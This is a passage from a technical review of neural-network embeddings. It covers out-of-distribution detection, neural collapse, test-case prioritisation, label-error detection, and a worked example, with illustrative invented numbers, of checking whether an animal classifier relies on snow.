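In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that such failures are inevitable. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the dogs' embeddings largely overlapped with the cats'.

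A second problem, which Li and colleagues found in ImageNet networks, is that many directions of the embedding don't help to detect a given kind of unfamiliar image. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others.

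They conclude that a classifier trained only on known classes can't be expected to recognise unknown ones. To estimate the best separation achievable in practice, they use a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar embeddings, but it also failed to separate the hardest datasets completely. That supports their argument, although a nonlinear detector might do better.

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about networks trained on a single domain, such as medical scans. They prove that the embedding discards everything that distinguishes this domain from others, so a picture from a different source may go undetected. The proof treats training as a search for the most compressed representation that still predicts the class. Cross-entropy alone does not require such compression, and classifiers in earlier experiments kept information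 about object size and position, so the result is best read as an extreme case.

Whether collapse helps or harms the detection of unfamiliar inputs is unsettled. Harun, Lee and colleagues found better detection in the more collapsed layer, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which nearly collapsed embeddings made detection worse. Both results are possible because tight classes help only if unfamiliar inputs fall outside them.

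### Choosing test cases

When labelling is expensive, engineers want to check the inputs that a network most likely got wrong. Distance-based methods assume that these inputs lie far from the training examples of the predicted class, or close to those of another class.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, compared such methods on 14 pairs of networks and datasets. Each method ranked the test inputs, and a score of 1 means that all the errors came first. These are averages of the 14 published scores:

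| Ranking method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.56 |
| How unusual the activations are (LSA) | 0.80 |
| Distance to the predicted class relative to other classes (DSA) | 0.88 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 |
| Uncertainty of the input and its neighbours (NNS) | 0.89 |
| Changes in the prediction during training, and the final margin (NCIP) | 0.91 |

Distances between activations gave almost no advantage over softmax confidence, which needs no stored training examples. This is expected if the head and the nearest-mean rule usually agree, because an embedding halfway between two class means is then also close to the head's boundary. Both methods miss the same kind of error, in which an input lies deep inside the wrong cluster.

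The best method, from Liu and colleagues, measures how much a prediction varies across 30 versions of the network saved during training. They use neural collapse only to choose the versions, based on how evenly the head's weight vectors are spaced. The method therefore relies on the training history rather than on neighbours in the final embedding, and it works only if those versions were saved.

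### Finding wrong labels and hidden groups

A photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat" may still have an embedding near those of other dog photographs. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) uses this to find mislabelled examples. The method takes embeddings from a network trained on the faulty labels, reduces their dimensions, fits a Gaussian model and flags the outliers. It found more of the mislabelled examples than the method it was designed to improve.

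Finding mislabelled images as outliers relies on the network still grouping images by their true class, which depends on when training stops. Earlier experiments showed that large networks can collapse even on random labels. Once a network has learned to label a dog as a cat, the dog's embedding may sit among the cats and no longer be an outlier. Embeddings from a network that did not train on that image avoid this problem.

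An analyst can instead use gradients to find wrong labels. The inner product of an example's head gradient with itself is ‖r‖² ‖h‖², which is large when the network does not fit the example's label. *Integrated Influence* (2025) compares several methods of this type on samples of 1,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10% of the labels changed at random. The methods found the wrong labels about equally well. The errors r shrink as the network fits the labels, so this approach can also fail if training goes on long enough.

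Clustering within a class can reveal groups that the labels don't mark, but only if the network has kept those groups apart. K-means returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, even when the data has no distinct groups. Nguyen and Kornblith also found that networks differing only in their random starting weights often group the same images differently. A cluster is therefore a reason to look at the images, but the analyst still needs to test separately what they have in common.

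### Checking one claim

Suppose an analyst is studying a network that classifies animals. Wolves photographed on snow seem to have other wolves on snow as their neighbours, and the analyst wants to claim that the model treats photographs with snow alike. The analyst has 400 further photographs of wolves, half of them with snow. The results below are invented to show how each check could change the conclusion.

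1. Use held-out images. Training images cluster more tightly than new ones, so the 400 photographs should come from outside the training set. They should also exclude the images in which the analyst first noticed the pattern.

2. Compare within the class. Across all animals, snowy photographs might be neighbours only because many of them show wolves. The analyst therefore looks only at wolves and counts how often an image and its nearest neighbour agree about snow. The result is 80%.

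3. Shuffle the labels. Reassigning the labels "snow" and "no snow" at random, many times, shows what chance would produce. Here it gives about 50%. If 90% of the photographs had snow, chance alone would give about 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), and a score of 80% would mean nothing.

4. Test an untrained network. Snow makes photographs bright, and an untrained network of the same design might score 72%. Training then accounts for at most the difference between 72% and 80%. The model randomisation test of Hanawa and colleagues follows the same logic.

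5. Repeat the test at several layers. A score that stays near 80% from the first layer to the last suggests that the network passes on a difference in brightness. A score that falls to 60% in the middle and then rises suggests that later layers make the distinction stronger again.

6. Train the network again from different random weights. The analyst should compare the scores of the two networks and not their individual coordinates, which have no reason to match. If the second network scores 55%, the claim holds only for the first.

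7. Intervene on the direction. All the previous checks concern where the embeddings lie, and none shows that snow affects the network's answers. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make the same point about probes, which can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

For the intervention, let d be the vector of length one that points from the mean embedding of wolves without snow to the mean of wolves with snow. Let m be the average of h · d over all the wolves. Replacing each embedding h with

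h − (h · d − m) d

gives every wolf the same value along d and leaves all other directions unchanged. The difference between the "wolf" and "dog" logits then falls by

(h · d − m) × (w_wolf − w_dog) · d.

If the first factor is 2 for a wolf on snow and the second is 1.5, the logit difference falls by 3, perhaps from 2 to −1. With only these two classes, the probability of "wolf" would drop from 88% to 27%, so snow would matter a great deal to this decision. If the second factor is 0, the probability does not change, however clearly the snowy photographs cluster. The analyst could then say that the network represents snow, but not that this direction affects its choice between wolf and dog.

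Removing a random direction in the same way shows how much change to expect from any edit. If the edit is at an earlier layer, the analyst has to run the rest of the network on the edited activations, because the formula applies only to the head.

An edited embedding may be one that no real photograph would produce. Editing the photographs instead, for instance by replacing the snow with grass, avoids relying on a single direction but can leave traces that the network also responds to. If both edits lower the probability of "wolf" by similar amounts, the analyst has good evidence that snow affects the network's decisions.
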